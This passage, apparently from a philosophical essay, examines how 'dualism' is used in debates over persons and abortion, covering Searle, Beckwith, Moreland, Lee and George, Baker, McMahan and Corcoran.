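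His main conclusion does not depend on property dualism. He holds that a human being is a person only while capable of conscious experience, a capacity he thinks first appears between 20 and 32 weeks of gestation. A physicalist could agree, and so could a substance dualist like Hasker, who thinks the brain produces the soul.

### Why Searle rejects the label

Perry cites John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) in support of his account of property dualism. But in that book Searle lists property dualism among the "Cartesian shibboleths" that he wants to overcome. He complains that philosophers who reject materialism usually adopt property dualism, and so accept a way of thinking that he had considered long discredited.

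Other readers besides Perry have classified Searle this way. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008, first published in 2002), Searle acknowledges that many people find his position very similar to property dualism. He sets out to explain the difference and to show that property dualism is mistaken.

As Searle describes them, property dualists divide the world into mutually exclusive categories of physical things, which exist whether or not anyone experiences them, and mental things, which exist only as someone experiences them. Because mental states do not reduce to brain states, property dualists conclude that mental states are something over and above the brain. They then struggle to explain how such states could affect anything physical.

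Searle thinks it is a mistake to divide the world into the mental and the physical. He asks whether election results in Florida or points scored in a football game are mental or physical, and finds the question uninteresting. In his view, we live in one world with many kinds of features, and how we sort them depends on our purposes.

Searle also distinguishes two senses in which consciousness might reduce to the brain. In his view, it reduces *causally*, because the activity of nerve cells produces every feature of it and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. But it does not reduce *ontologically*, because a pain exists only when somebody experiences it, whereas nerve cells exist whether or not anyone experiences them. Property dualists would agree that consciousness is ontologically irreducible, but Searle denies that this makes it something over and above the brain.

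Searle compares consciousness to the solidity of the pistons in a car engine. The engine contains nothing but molecules, and the pistons' solidity is a state that those molecules are in. Consciousness is likewise a state that a system of nerve cells is in. He thinks property dualists wrongly picture the brain giving off consciousness as a pan of boiling water gives off steam. The engine also shows why he is not worried about epiphenomenalism. A piston's solidity has no powers beyond those of its molecules, but it still makes a difference, since a piston made of butter would not work.

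Many critics think Searle is a property dualist despite his denials. Feser's essay "Why Searle Is a Property Dualist", which he recommends in Feser (2009), argues that Searle's objections to materialism commit him to the view he rejects. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle confuses causing with constituting. Molecules constitute the solidity of a piston, but a cause and its effect are ordinarily distinct. If nerve cells cause consciousness, and consciousness is not reducible to them, then it exists in addition to them. Sepetyi thinks Searle's refusal to say "over and above" changes only his wording.

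*How can Searle avoid property dualism?* offers a milder criticism. According to its abstract, Searle needs a further argument for his position to fall between dualism and materialism, and the paper tries to supply one.

Searle's critics seem to have found a real difficulty. Searle says that consciousness is a state of the brain just as solidity is a state of a piston, but he also says that solidity reduces ontologically to the behaviour of molecules and that consciousness does not reduce ontologically to the behaviour of nerve cells. So his comparison fails on ontological reduction, the issue that divides physicalists from property dualists. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, also questions whether minds are related to brains as liquidity is to molecules.

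Searle might answer that he is talking only about descriptions. He does say that a complete description of the brain's objective features would not describe its subjective ones, and a predicate dualist could agree. But that answer would put him closer to materialism than he wants to be.

Neither side of this dispute supports Perry's use of the comparison with liquidity to define property dualism. If consciousness is like liquidity, Searle is not a property dualist, and if his critics are right, he is one only because consciousness is unlike liquidity.

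Sepetyi adds that since 2001 Searle has also believed in an irreducible self that makes decisions and is more than a stream of experiences. Sepetyi calls this view a hybrid of property dualism and substance dualism, and thinks it fits badly with Searle's claim that experiences are states of the brain. If there is such a self, one would expect the experiences to belong to it.

### What the substance view means by "substance"

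In bioethics, a "substance" is usually an individual thing of a certain kind. *The Explanatory Power of the Substance View of Persons* (Beckwith 2004) gives George W. Bush as an example of a human substance and Lassie as a canine one. According to the substance view, a human being has intrinsic value because of the kind of thing it is, a rational moral agent. It remains that kind of thing for as long as it exists, whether or not it can yet reason or act.

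Beckwith takes his definition of a human substance from the philosopher W. Norris Clarke. Such a substance exists in itself rather than as part of something else, holds its properties together, stays the same individual through change, and tends by its nature to act and to communicate with others. This combines something like the independence and persistence definitions of substance. But like Boethius's definition of a person, it does not require anything immaterial.

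Like Boethius, Beckwith holds that a human being who cannot yet reason is still rational by nature. He argues that, in the same way, a kitten that died before it ever purred would still have been a cat. He concludes that an embryo is already a person, with abilities it has not yet developed.

Beckwith's main argument concerns an imaginary Uncle Jed, who spends two years in a coma. Jed wakes with no memories, unable to speak, reason or think about himself, and has to learn everything again. Beckwith believes that killing Jed during the coma would have been wrong. He argues that the reason cannot be what Jed was able to do at the time, or that his old memories would return, since they never do. He concludes that Jed's value lies in the kind of being he is, and that an embryo is the same kind of being. David Boonin, who defends abortion rights, discusses a similar case and accepts that such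 a patient might not have the same right to life as other adults.

Another way to resist the argument is to point out that Jed, despite losing his memories, still has a brain that will be able to support consciousness when it recovers, while an early embryo has no brain. On McMahan's account, the mind that will wake up in Jed already exists, but the embryo does not yet have a mind. So one can think it wrong to kill Jed without thinking that an embryo has the same claim to life.

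Beckwith also argues that abilities such as reasoning come in degrees, so if human value depended on them, cleverer people would be worth more. Opponents can reply that value might depend only on reaching a certain threshold. In law, for example, everyone over 18 is equally an adult, although some are much older than others. Opponents would then have to explain why the threshold belongs where they put it, which may be difficult.

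Neither of these arguments mentions a soul, and an animalist who believed that human beings are wholly physical could accept both. Beckwith also observes that many defenders of abortion rights agree that an adult is the same individual as the foetus she once was. They disagree with him about whether she had intrinsic value from the beginning, a question that nothing in the philosophy of mind settles.

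### Moreland's "property-things"

The vocabulary is more confusing in Moreland's *Humanness, Personhood, and The Right to Die* (1995). Moreland criticises Robert Wennberg, a Christian writer who thinks that a permanently unconscious patient is still a living human being but no longer a person. According to Moreland, Wennberg mistakenly treats persons as "property-things" instead of substances.

A property-thing, in Moreland's sense, is an ordered collection of parts, such as a table or a car. The parts come before the whole, and a car door is still a car door after it is removed. In a substance, such as a living organism, the whole comes before the parts. A heart is what it is because of its place in the organism, and Aristotle held that a severed hand is, strictly speaking, no longer a human hand. Moreland adds that a substance stays exactly the same thing when its parts change, but a property-thing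 does not.

Moreland illustrates Wennberg's view with water. When water boils, the molecules remain but the wetness disappears, because wetness requires the molecules to be arranged in a certain way. Similarly, when severe brain damage destroys the capacity for consciousness, the human being remains, but Wennberg thinks the person is gone. Perry used wetness to explain what the *mind* is, while Moreland uses it to explain how *personhood* could be a property that human beings can lose.

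The views that persons are property-things and that persons are substances are distinct from property dualism and substance dualism, although the similar names might lead a reader to equate them. Cars, for example, are property-things, but nobody holds a dualist view of them. Moreland even says that on Wennberg's account personhood supervenes on the structure of a living human being, whereas property dualists deny that consciousness supervenes on anything physical.

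Saying that a human being can gain or lose personhood is no more dualistic than saying that a woman can become a grandmother. This claim treats "person" as a word for a stage of life, which both physicalists and dualists can do.

Moreland seems to miss this when he complains that we can find wetness by inspecting water, but cannot find personhood by inspecting a brain. His point may be a reason to doubt that *consciousness* is like wetness. But Wennberg could accept that consciousness is more than brain activity and still hold that a human being is a person only while capable of consciousness.

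The article is especially confusing because Moreland is a substance dualist who also defends the substance view. He writes that a human person is identical to "his substantial soul", which directs the body's biological processes as well as its mental life. So he believes that the person is present as long as the body functions as a unit. Yet he calls Wennberg's view "too Cartesian". Moreland himself identifies a person with a soul, while on his account Wennberg treats the soul as a property, so the criticism makes sense only if a "Cartesian" is someone who defines persons by their mental lives.

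People can confuse these matters without mentioning dualism. Blackshaw (2019), in *Schrödinger's fetus examined*, discusses Joona Räsänen, who wants to accept both that each of us was once an early foetus and that early abortion kills nobody but only prevents someone from coming into existence. But if you were once a foetus, an abortion then would have killed you, an individual who already existed. Blackshaw thinks that Räsänen has confused who someone is with whether that individual is a person. He suggests that Räsänen means that abortion prevents a *person* from coming into existence. Even this wording could mislead, because if "person" refers to a stage of life, nobody new comes into existence when a foetus becomes a person.

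### Inferring a soul from a view about embryos

Perry's essay contains a second mistake, about his opponents. He considers the Vatican's position that a person is fully present from conception. He says that because an embryo has no brain, this view "seems to reflect a belief in an immaterial mind". He believes he has already refuted immaterial minds, and counts this as part of his refutation of the Vatican's position.

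The inference depends on the further premise that a person must have a mind at every moment of her existence. If that were true, a person without a brain would need a mind that did not depend on one. But defenders of the substance view reject the premise. They think an embryo is a person because it belongs to a kind of being that naturally develops a mind, just as Cartman belongs to a kind that naturally develops a purr. The belief in an immaterial mind follows only when Perry combines their claim about when persons begin with his own claim about what persons are.

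His other argument against them has a similar fault. He reasons that if a single cell with human DNA can be a person, then a person should not count as dead until the last such cell has died. But on the substance view, the embryo is a person because it is a whole human organism, not because it contains human DNA. An organism can die while some of its cells live on. So Moreland favours a criterion of death based on whether the organism as a whole has permanently stopped functioning.

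The psychologist Paul Bloom made a more influential version of the inference during the 2004 American election campaign. In *The Duel Between Body and Soul*, an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Bloom (2004) argued that almost everyone assumes dualism about human nature, and that science has shown it to be false. He wrote that people who ask when life begins are really asking about the soul rather than biology, because they want to know about "the magical moment" at which a cluster of cells becomes more than a physical thing. He thought there was no such moment for science to discover, since mental life comes from the brain.

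Some people think of abortion as a question about souls. In Edge's *Natural-Born Dualists*, Bloom recalls President Clinton telling a town meeting that people on both sides value human life and disagree only about when the soul enters the body. This does not show that everyone who believes a person exists from conception is reasoning about souls.

Patrick Lee and Robert George made this reply in *Delusions of Dualism* (National Review, September 2004) and expanded it in *Dualistic Delusions* (First Things, 2005). If dualism means that a person is a mind that merely has a body, they agree with Bloom that it is widespread and mistaken. Their argument starts from the embryo's physical characteristics. Embryology textbooks state that a new human individual begins at fertilisation. Lee and George add the moral premise that every human individual has intrinsic dignity, and conclude that the embryo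 has it. They do believe that the embryo has a soul, but they infer this from its being a human organism.

This is a good answer to the claim that Lee and George's argument starts from a soul, but it is less clear that the argument could do without one. They also say that if thought and free choice were only brain processes, human beings would differ from other animals merely in degree and would have no special dignity. So, although they can say when a human being begins without appealing to anything immaterial, by their own account they need something immaterial to explain why that matters so much. A physicalist who wanted to defend the substance view would have to find another basis for human dignity.

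Lee and George argue for this immaterial element from the nature of concepts. They say that when we think about what an animal is, rather than about a particular dog, we are thinking about something not confined to any place or time. They hold that every material action is directed at something confined to a place and time, so this kind of thinking cannot be a material action. But the printed word "animal" applies to animals everywhere, although it is only ink on a page. Lee and George would presumably answer that the word has its meaning only because people think. That may be true, but they would still have to show that a brain could not have thoughts with general meanings, and the example of the dog does not show this.

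Their position is also closer to substance dualism than their titles suggest. They describe human beings as essentially physical organisms, but say that this immaterial aspect does not depend on matter for its existence. By the independence definition, something that could exist without matter looks like an immaterial substance, even if it is naturally part of a living body. They would answer that the immaterial aspect is not the whole self. This separates them from anyone who identifies a person with a soul, but it doesn't separate them from Swinburne, who thinks that a living person is a soul and a body together.

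Lee and George also accuse Bloom of being a dualist without realising it. He seems to think that a human being has intrinsic value only while it has a functioning mind, and they conclude that he implicitly separates the person from the body. This repeats the mistake they have just criticised, because it infers a theory of what persons *are* from a view about what makes them *valuable*. Someone may value a violin only for its tone without believing that the violin is a tone. Bloom (2005) says outright that we are "soulless bodies". Even if he is wrong about what gives human beings their value, that would not make him a dualist.

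Bloom and his critics also assume that morality has rested on an immaterial soul, but at least some of it never has. Many people already believe that it is wrong to torture a dog because dogs can suffer, whether or not they have souls. Yet Bloom writes that rejecting dualism seems to lower people's moral status, and that morality therefore needs a new foundation without souls. Lee and George likewise think that materialism would undermine human dignity.

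### Whether people are natural dualists

Bloom claims more broadly that dualism comes naturally to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some support for this. Data from infant psychology suggest that people in any culture may naturally think of themselves as having a soul or self that can survive the body, and practices of communicating with the spirits of the dead seem to be universal. But the entry cautions, citing a 2008 paper by K. Mitch Hodge, that belief in some kind of substance dualism may be much more widespread than belief in Descartes's version.

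The caution seems justified, since the ghosts in stories have locations and Descartes's souls do not. Belief in survival also does not show that people believe in a single lasting soul. According to the same entry, Buddhist philosophers have often believed in reincarnation while holding that the self is only a series of brief events. They believe in life after death but would not count as substance dualists by the persistence definition.

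Bloom's examples mostly concern substances. He mentions a Vatican statement against human cloning that said clones would not have identical souls, since scientists might create new bodies but only God could create new souls. A person who worries about clones' souls is thinking of the soul as a separate thing that a body may or may not have.

In *Descartes' baby, the soul and art*, a review of Bloom's 2004 book on belief in souls, Harnad suggests that people use the idea of a soul to fill a gap in their understanding of how feelings cause anything. If so, people start with a puzzle about feelings and add the soul to solve it. Property dualists find feelings just as puzzling but do not add the soul. Someone could therefore have a strong intuition that pain is not physical without having any intuition about what kind of thing is in pain.

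This makes it difficult to measure "intuitive dualism" with a single question. If asked only whether the mind and the brain are separate, someone who believes in ghosts would give the same answer as someone persuaded by the story of Mary. A physicalist who thinks of the mind as something the brain does, as digestion is something the stomach does, might give that answer too. Researchers could test for property dualism by asking whether an exact physical copy of a person could feel nothing. To test for substance dualism, they would also have to ask whether the person could exist without any body, and whether anything immaterial is part of her now.

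## Whether psychological accounts of the person are dualist

Lee and George call Bloom a dualist because of what he thinks gives a human being value. They also apply the term to people who hold that a person begins after her organism does, or ends before it does. In First Things, they wrote that many defenders of abortion suppose a person is a consciousness that "has or inhabits a body", and so hold that the organism and the person came into existence at different times. They call this body-self dualism.

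If the woman in the dentist's chair began to exist some months after her organism did, she and the organism seem to be two things, because one thing cannot have two beginnings. But it doesn't follow that she is a consciousness inhabiting the organism. Lee and George infer the difference in dates from the inhabiting consciousness. To show that someone who asserts only the difference in dates is committed to an inhabiting consciousness, they would need the reverse inference, and views without any inhabiting consciousness also imply that difference.

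The charge also does not apply to philosophers who use "person" for a stage of life, since becoming a person does not then bring a second thing into existence. It does apply to those who say that *we* begin to exist after the human organism does, or stop existing before it does. Baker says this, as does McMahan (2007), who argues in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research* that none of us was ever an embryo.

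### Grisez and the "new morality"

The charge of dualism goes back at least to the 1970s and the Catholic moral philosopher Germain Grisez. His *Dualism and the New Morality* (1977), a paper for a congress on the seven-hundredth anniversary of Aquinas's death, starts from the dogma that Mary entered heaven body and soul. Grisez concludes that eternal life will not be ghostly, and that even now "we are not selves having and using bodies" but bodies of a special, rational kind.

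Grisez believed that most modern philosophers had denied this. Descartes made the person a thinking subject, Hume a consciousness unified by memory, and Kant an autonomous moral will. From early on, the charge also covered Marxists and pragmatists, although Grisez acknowledged that they believe in nothing beyond nature. He argued that they treat the human body as raw material and an instrument for achieving values that exist only in consciousness.

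Grisez thought that this dualism lay behind the "new morality" about sex and killing. If a person is not her body, destroying the body's life does not directly attack anything valuable in the person. His clearest example was Joseph Fletcher, who wrote on medical ethics and described the body and its organs as part of "what is over against us". The charge of dualism fits Fletcher fairly well, because he places everything personal outside physical nature. But it fits the Marxists badly, because someone can think both that only conscious life has value and that a human animal lives that life.

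Grisez also accused the majority of the papal commission on birth control of dualism, although these theologians had written that biological processes are not a separate part of a human being. They had also written that biological fertility ought to be taken up into the human sphere, and Grisez replied that nothing can take on what it already is. Meanwhile, some critics of Pope Paul VI accused him of dualism because his encyclical *Humanae vitae* seemed to base sexual norms on mere physiology. Both accusations were about the moral weight of biological processes rather than about souls, and each side used "dualism" for what it saw as the other's mistake.

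In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez refers readers to a fuller treatment in a 1979 book on euthanasia that he wrote with Joseph Boyle.

### The argument from sensation

Lee and George (2007) defended the charge at book length in *Body-Self Dualism in Contemporary Ethics and Politics*. According to Brian Robinson (2009), in a review of the same title, the book mainly argues that many positions on sexual ethics, abortion and euthanasia imply that a person and her body are two different things, which Lee and George think cannot be right. They therefore object to any view on which a person is not identical to her body, whatever that view says a person is made of.

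The main argument is in the opening chapter, Lee and George's *Human Beings Are Animals*, and develops one that Aquinas used against Plato:

1. Sensing is a bodily act that a living being performs.
2. So whatever senses is a bodily entity, an animal.
3. In human beings, what senses is also what understands, and what is aware of itself by means of concepts.
4. So what understands, which each of us calls "I", is a bodily entity, and not a spiritual one that uses the body as an external tool.

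They had illustrated step 3 in National Review with the example of reading. Suppose the dentist gives the woman an appointment card. She sees the ink marks and understands that she has to come back on Thursday. If one thing saw the marks and a different thing understood the message, it is hard to see how anybody could read the card.

Lee and George expect most resistance to step 1. Substance dualists deny it, and so do "no-subject" theorists, who think a person is only a series of experiences. To support the step, Lee and George point out that animals sense with bodily organs, including parts of the brain. They also argue that an animal's activities need something lasting to unify them. John Haldane considers this a telling point in *Dueling Dualism*, his review of the book in First Things. If an animal's features and activities are aspects of one thing, rather than merely occurring together,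 then some enduring substance must have them all.

A substance dualist can reply that "sensing" has two meanings. When the dentist taps the woman's bad molar, nerves carry a signal to her brain, and it hurts. If sensing is what the nerves and brain do, it is a bodily act, but the dualist will deny that whatever does it also thinks. If sensing is the hurting, it seems to belong to whoever is thinking about it, but then step 1 assumes what dualists dispute. Lee and George think that the hurting itself is something the animal does with its organs. This is the natural view of a dog with a sore paw, and it would be surprising if people were very different. Still, a dualist can say that the organs cause the pain but don't feel it.

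Lee and George's own account of thought raises another difficulty. Their next chapter, *Human Beings Are Persons*, acknowledges that the argument may seem to commit them to physicalism, which they reject. They hold that conceptual thought is not a bodily act. Someone could then run their argument in reverse. If thinking is a non-bodily act, then what thinks is a non-bodily thing, and since what thinks also senses, what senses is a non-bodily thing. To block this, they have to say that a non-bodily act shows only that its agent is *partly* non-bodily.

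That is sensible, but it also weakens step 2. By the same standard, a bodily act shows only that its agent is partly bodily. Swinburne already believes this, since he thinks a living person is a soul and a body together. So the argument counts against the view that a person is only a soul, but much less clearly against Swinburne's view.

The argument also leaves open whether human beings are wholly physical. Haldane notes that "whole-person physicalism", a kind of materialism, could accept much of it. To show that something in us is immaterial, Lee and George add that concepts have non-physical content and that the act of grasping them is therefore non-physical. Haldane, who admires the book, suspects that this transfers a property of the content to the act, and observes that a glass containing Scotch is not itself alcoholic.

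Property dualists can accept all four steps. Suppose the woman is an animal and her ache is something over and above her physical properties. Then an animal feels the ache with a bodily organ, as step 1 requires. Step 1 doesn't imply that the physical facts about the organ are enough to produce the feeling. So a property dualist who is also an animalist is not a body-self dualist.

Any animalist could use the argument from sensation, even one who doesn't share Lee and George's belief that the soul is the form of the body. *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations* (2025) observes that most animalists don't hold this belief, and argues that Aquinas's account helps with two hard cases that critics raise against animalism. That help may be a reason to prefer Aquinas's version of animalism, but the argument from sensation gives no reason to prefer it.

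### Two things, neither of them immaterial

Baker and McMahan could accept most of step 4 as Lee and George word it. Baker thinks that a human person always has a body, and McMahan thinks that each of us is realised in part of a brain, so neither believes in a spiritual entity that uses the body as a tool. They disagree with Lee and George at step 2, which moves from "a bodily entity" to "an animal".

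A bronze statue shows why this is a further claim. If constitution theorists are right, the statue and the bronze it is made of are two things. But nobody supposes that the statue inhabits the bronze or has an immaterial part. It is a physical object that weighs as much as the bronze. Lecture notes titled *Baker on constitution and the afterlife* make the same point about a driving licence and the plastic it is made of, whose relationship seems quite unlike that of a soul to a body.

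In *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, Baker (2014) agrees with Swinburne that a person is not the same thing as her body, could survive a complete change of body, and persists in a way that nothing more basic explains. She also rejects the causal closure of the physical. But she thinks that a human person must always have *some* body, if only a bionic one, and her account of the natural world includes no immaterial objects or properties.

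Baker's reason for distinguishing persons from bodies is also quite general. She imagines a "drinkalator", a device that mixes air and water to make soft drinks and has exactly the same structure as a carburettor. In her view, no drinkalator is a carburettor, because the intentions of designers and users determine what kind of thing an artefact is. She is therefore not making a special exception for persons. She writes "I am no dualist" because she believes in more than two kinds of thing, and she thinks her critics should complain that she believes in too many.

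McMahan (1995) is a harder case because he accepts the label, describing *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* as an argument for "a form of mind-body dualism". He says that the person and the organism are distinct things and that each needs its own account of death. He also admits that he does not understand how the two are related. Someone who read only this paper could reasonably suspect him of believing in something like a soul.

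His arguments don't require one, however. In one argument, he imagines people whose biological development runs backwards, so that they become babies, then foetuses, and finally single cells. He finds it hard to believe that anyone would survive to the end of the process. Marquis (2003), reviewing McMahan's later book *The Ethics of Killing*, reports another argument, about conjoined twins with two heads and one body. There are two people but apparently only one organism, and two people cannot both be identical with one organism. An animalist might answer that there are really two overlapping organisms. But even if McMahan is right that the twins are distinct from the organism, each could still be wholly physical.

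According to Marquis, McMahan suggests thinking of this "radical dualism" as the relation between a part and a whole. A cherry stone, for example, is distinct from the cherry. It hardens after the fruit has begun to grow and remains after someone has eaten the rest, but it is as material as the flesh around it. Marquis adds that McMahan's account seems to rule out an afterlife, unless what goes to heaven is an embodied mind. Few people would expect a dualist view to rule out an afterlife.

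Marquis also doubts that McMahan has shown that we are not organisms. He thinks McMahan assumes that if we are organisms, we could not have been or become anything else. Most people, in his view, do not believe this. Those who expect an afterlife, for example, may think they are organisms now and will be something different later.

Even professed dualists do not always use "dualism" to imply immateriality. Lowe called himself a substance dualist because he thought that persons and their bodies are distinct substances with different persistence conditions, which is close to Lee and George's sense of the term. But he said that a body and the matter it consists of at a given time also have different persistence conditions. Similarly, a tree outlasts most of its molecules, and accepting this does not commit anyone to dualism about trees.

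Lee and George are entitled to define their own term, and Baker and McMahan are body-self dualists by the book's definition. But Lee and George do not always keep to that definition. In National Review, they described dualism as the idea that a person has a body "rather than being a bodily entity", which fits neither Baker nor McMahan. They also say that body-self dualists typically treat the body as a mere tool. That may be natural for someone who thinks she is a soul, but not for someone who thinks her body constitutes her as bronze constitutes a statue, since a statue does not use its bronze as a tool.

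The table separates the two claims that "dualism" runs together here.

| | Are the person and the organism two things? | Is the person, or part of her, an immaterial substance? |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, Swinburne | Yes | Yes |
| Lowe | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Baker, McMahan | Yes | No |
| Olson | No | No |
| A property dualist who is an animalist | No | No |
| Lee and George | No | Disputed |

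### Two sides that both claim Aquinas

Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro, who are substance dualists, objected to the charge for a different reason in a reply to Lee and George in First Things' *Letters* (2005). They accept that they are dualists but deny that anything disreputable follows. They complain that people now associate the word with contempt for the body, as if the body were a tool or a prison. They say dualists insist that mind and body depend closely on each other in this life, and so are no more likely than materialists to favour sexual liberalism. They add that many opponents of slavery were committed dualists.

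Lee and George answered that they had rejected dualism because of the argument from sensation, not because of its moral consequences. They also said that body-self dualism does not entail accepting abortion, but "facilitates" it and is often an unstated premise in arguments for it. This is a claim about how people tend to reason, so supporting it would take evidence about people.

Both sides cited Aquinas in support of their view. Goetz and Taliaferro pointed out that he considered the soul more than a form in the way a shape is. He held that God creates it directly and that it can exist without the body. Lee and George agreed, but replied that Aquinas also thought the soul is incomplete by nature and the person is a composite of soul and body. They cited the Council of Vienne (1311–1312), which defined the soul as essentially the form of the body.

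Both sides describe Aquinas accurately, and they differ less than the word "dualism" suggests. Both believe in something immaterial that can exist without a body, but they disagree about whether it is the person. When Lee and George reject "dualism", they are rejecting the claim that the person is this immaterial thing, which Baker and McMahan also reject.

Goetz and Taliaferro argued that if a person is identical to an animal body, destroying the body destroys the person, and praying to a dead saint makes no sense. Lee and George replied that they identify the person with neither the animal body alone nor the soul alone. On their view, the saint's soul can hear prayers while it waits for the resurrection of the body.

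Goetz and Taliaferro's other theological objection was that if Jesus is the same thing as the body born to Mary, he cannot have existed before it, yet Christians believe he did. Lee and George answered that he is one divine person who always existed and took on a human nature, so he *is* the living human animal born to Mary although he existed before it. They would no doubt say that this case is unique, but it means that even they do not always treat a difference in starting dates as proof that a person is something other than a living human animal.

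Taliaferro later wrote an endorsement for the book, calling it "a rigorous, bold defense" of the material unity of persons.

### One thought and two thinkers

The views that Lee and George group together do share a difficulty, known as the thinking-animal problem. If the woman and her organism are two things, and the organism has working eyes and a working brain, it is hard to say why the organism does not also see and think. Starting from sensation makes the problem slightly harder to avoid, because although some philosophers are prepared to deny that a human animal can do sums, denying that it can have a toothache is less plausible.

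A constitution theorist can point out that a ten-kilogram statue and the bronze it is made of do not weigh twenty kilograms together, because they share the same matter. Perhaps the woman and the organism in the chair likewise share the same brain activity, and so share a single toothache. This seems a reasonable answer if the ache is nothing over and above the brain activity, but it does not explain how she can know which of the two she is.

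The answer is less useful to a property dualist. If a basic law adds the ache to the physical facts, that law must also determine whether the ache belongs to the woman, the organism or both, and their shared matter does not settle which. So distinguishing persons from organisms seems to create a bigger problem for property dualists than for physicalists. If the distinction were itself a form of dualism about the mind, one would expect it to create a bigger problem for physicalists.

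Lee and George have a version of the problem too. They say that the souls of dead saints keep their intellect and will, although a soul is not a person. If so, a soul can understand things by itself, and the woman in the chair already has a soul. Either her soul is thinking now, in which case there are two thinkers in the chair, or it will become a thinker only when she dies. Followers of Aquinas generally choose the second answer and say that, while she lives, *she* thinks by means of her soul. But it would be strange for a soul to become a thinker by losing the brain that had supplied everything she thought about.

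## What either dualism implies about abortion, unconsciousness and death

Lee and George think dualism makes it easier to accept abortion. Moreland and Rae (2000), in *Body & Soul*, believe almost the opposite. They say that belief in the soul has declined while medical ethics has fallen into crisis, and that this is "no accident". Bellantoni (2011), in *Getting Too Personal?*, takes Moreland and Rae to hold that only a dualist understanding of persons can serve as a basis for bioethics.

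### Whether protecting life requires a soul

Corcoran (2003), in *Material Persons, Immaterial Souls and an Ethic of Life*, disagrees. He is a Christian who accepts the constitution view, so he thinks that human persons are wholly physical. He reconstructs Moreland and Rae's argument roughly as follows:

1. If human persons are wholly physical, being a person depends on having certain psychological capacities.
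2. Some human organisms, such as early foetuses, lack these capacities and so are not persons.
3. If a human organism is not a person, its moral status is too low to oblige anyone to protect its life.
4. So if human persons are wholly physical, nobody has to protect the lives of early foetuses.

Corcoran objects to step 3, which he says Moreland and Rae assert but never defend. A theory of what persons are does not tell us how to treat things that are not persons. Dogs are not persons, for example, but it doesn't follow that we may treat them however we like. Beauchamp (1999), in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*, makes the point more generally. He imagines a being that is rational and self-conscious and acts for purposes, which might be a computer or an evil demon. Nothing follows about how to treat it without a moral principle, such as respect for persons. Beauchamp also thinks the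 capacity to suffer gives a creature some moral standing whether or not it is a person.

Even with step 3, the argument would not apply to assisted suicide, which is one of Moreland and Rae's main topics. Patients who ask a doctor to help them die can usually think and choose, so physicalists also count them as persons.

A physicalist can oppose abortion without appealing to a soul by adding a moral premise. Corcoran suggests that it is wrong to destroy a potential person, or that killing any member of the biological human community weakens the bonds that the community needs. He also believes that God intends every human organism to constitute a person. People can dispute each of these premises.

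Dualists also need a moral premise, because even if every embryo has a soul, killing one is wrong only if it is wrong to kill things with souls. Moreland and Rae accept that animals have souls too. Reichenbach (2002), in *Moreland & Rae, Body and Soul*, reports their view that a pregnant woman has a duty to undergo surgery that would correct defects in her foetus. Their reason, that the child depends on her completely, is a claim about what parents owe their children.

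Corcoran seems right that no account of persons creates a duty by itself, but an account can determine which moral premises are useful. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong when it deprives the victim of a valuable future. An animalist can apply this to a foetus, because the foetus will itself be an adult one day. On the constitution view, no foetus is ever identical with a person, so the valuable future seems to belong to somebody else. Corcoran answers that a foetus is a potential person in the sense that it will come to constitute one. That may be a reason to protect the foetus, but it is not Marquis's reason, because the foetus would not lose a valuable future of its own, just as a lump of bronze loses nothing if nobody makes it into a statue.

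Corcoran adds that some followers of Aquinas have the same difficulty. On one reading, Aquinas thought the human soul arrives around the third month. A human being made of the same matter then replaces the earlier organism, which does not itself become a human being.

### Whether death ends a person who has a soul

Corcoran also argues that belief in souls removes the most obvious objection to abortion, which is that it ends a person's existence. On every dualist view that Christian philosophers currently defend, he says, a soul could survive the death of its organism and carry the person's identity with it. So an abortion destroys an organism that can cease to exist without any person ceasing to exist.

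Corcoran's conclusion follows only for dualists who think that the soul always does survive death, not just that it could. A dualist writing for Biola University holds that souls do not persist "under their own steam" without the brains that generate them, so surviving death would take a miracle. On that view, an abortion late enough for there to be a soul would end a person's existence unless God intervened. Moreland and Rae, by contrast, hold that a soul, once created, never ceases to exist. But they also mention followers of Aquinas who identify the person with the soul and body together. These followers could say that the soul survives and the person does not, although Moreland and Rae think that Christians should not say so.

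Where Corcoran's reasoning applies, it applies to every death. If the soul always survives and takes the person with it, then shooting an adult doesn't end a person's existence either, yet no dualist concludes that murder is harmless. People can suffer terrible harm and still exist. Kidnappers who take a woman to a distant country, where she will never see her family again, take away the life she had without ending her existence. A dualist can say that killing does something similar. In another essay for Biola University, a dualist rejects the Platonic idea that the soul is better off without its body and notes that every major Christian tradition looks forward to the body's resurrection.

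Corcoran's own reply to a different objection supports this. He believes that God will raise the dead, so he has to explain why killing is wrong if its effects are temporary. He imagines his son destroying a table that Corcoran had made and would certainly restore. The son would still have acted wrongly, because he defied his father's purpose in making it. A dualist can reason in the same way about separating a soul from its body. Corcoran's argument shows only that dualists, like physicalists, have to explain what is bad about death, and that the existence of the soul is not enough to explain it.

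### When a soul is present

The novelist Walker Percy wrote that biology had settled that an individual human life begins at conception. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, replies that even if a human organism begins then, *we* began then only if we are organisms. He finds it surprising that Percy, a Catholic, assumes that we are. If each of us is a soul, or has a soul as an essential part, we may have begun to exist later than our organisms did.

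Believers in the soul have disagreed widely about when it begins to exist. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Plato and some of his Jewish and Christian admirers thought that souls exist before conception. Moreland and Rae say that the soul is there from conception. Beckwith, in *Of souls, selves, and cerebrums*, presents the substance view as a form of substance dualism, though his earlier arguments for that view did not require dualism. He leaves open whether a human being begins at conception or about two weeks later, when a line of cells called the *primitive streak* forms and marks the axis of the future body.

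Beckwith is replying to Kenneth Himma, another dualist, who thinks there is no moral person until the brain becomes active. In *What Philosophy of Mind Can Tell Us About the Morality of Abortion*, Himma (2003) argues for the same condition assuming that materialism is true, so the condition does not depend on his belief in an immaterial mind. His important premise is that a person must be or have a self that can experience things, and Beckwith rejects it.

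Beckwith's counterexample is a proposal to remove some brain cells from a cloned embryo, so that it grows into a body without consciousness and can supply its older twin with organs. Most people find this appalling, but Beckwith argues that if nobody exists before the brain is active, the procedure wrongs nobody. One could answer that a practice can be wrong without a victim, as many people think mutilating a corpse is. Still, people naturally feel that the procedure takes something from the embryo, and Himma has to explain why this feeling is mistaken.

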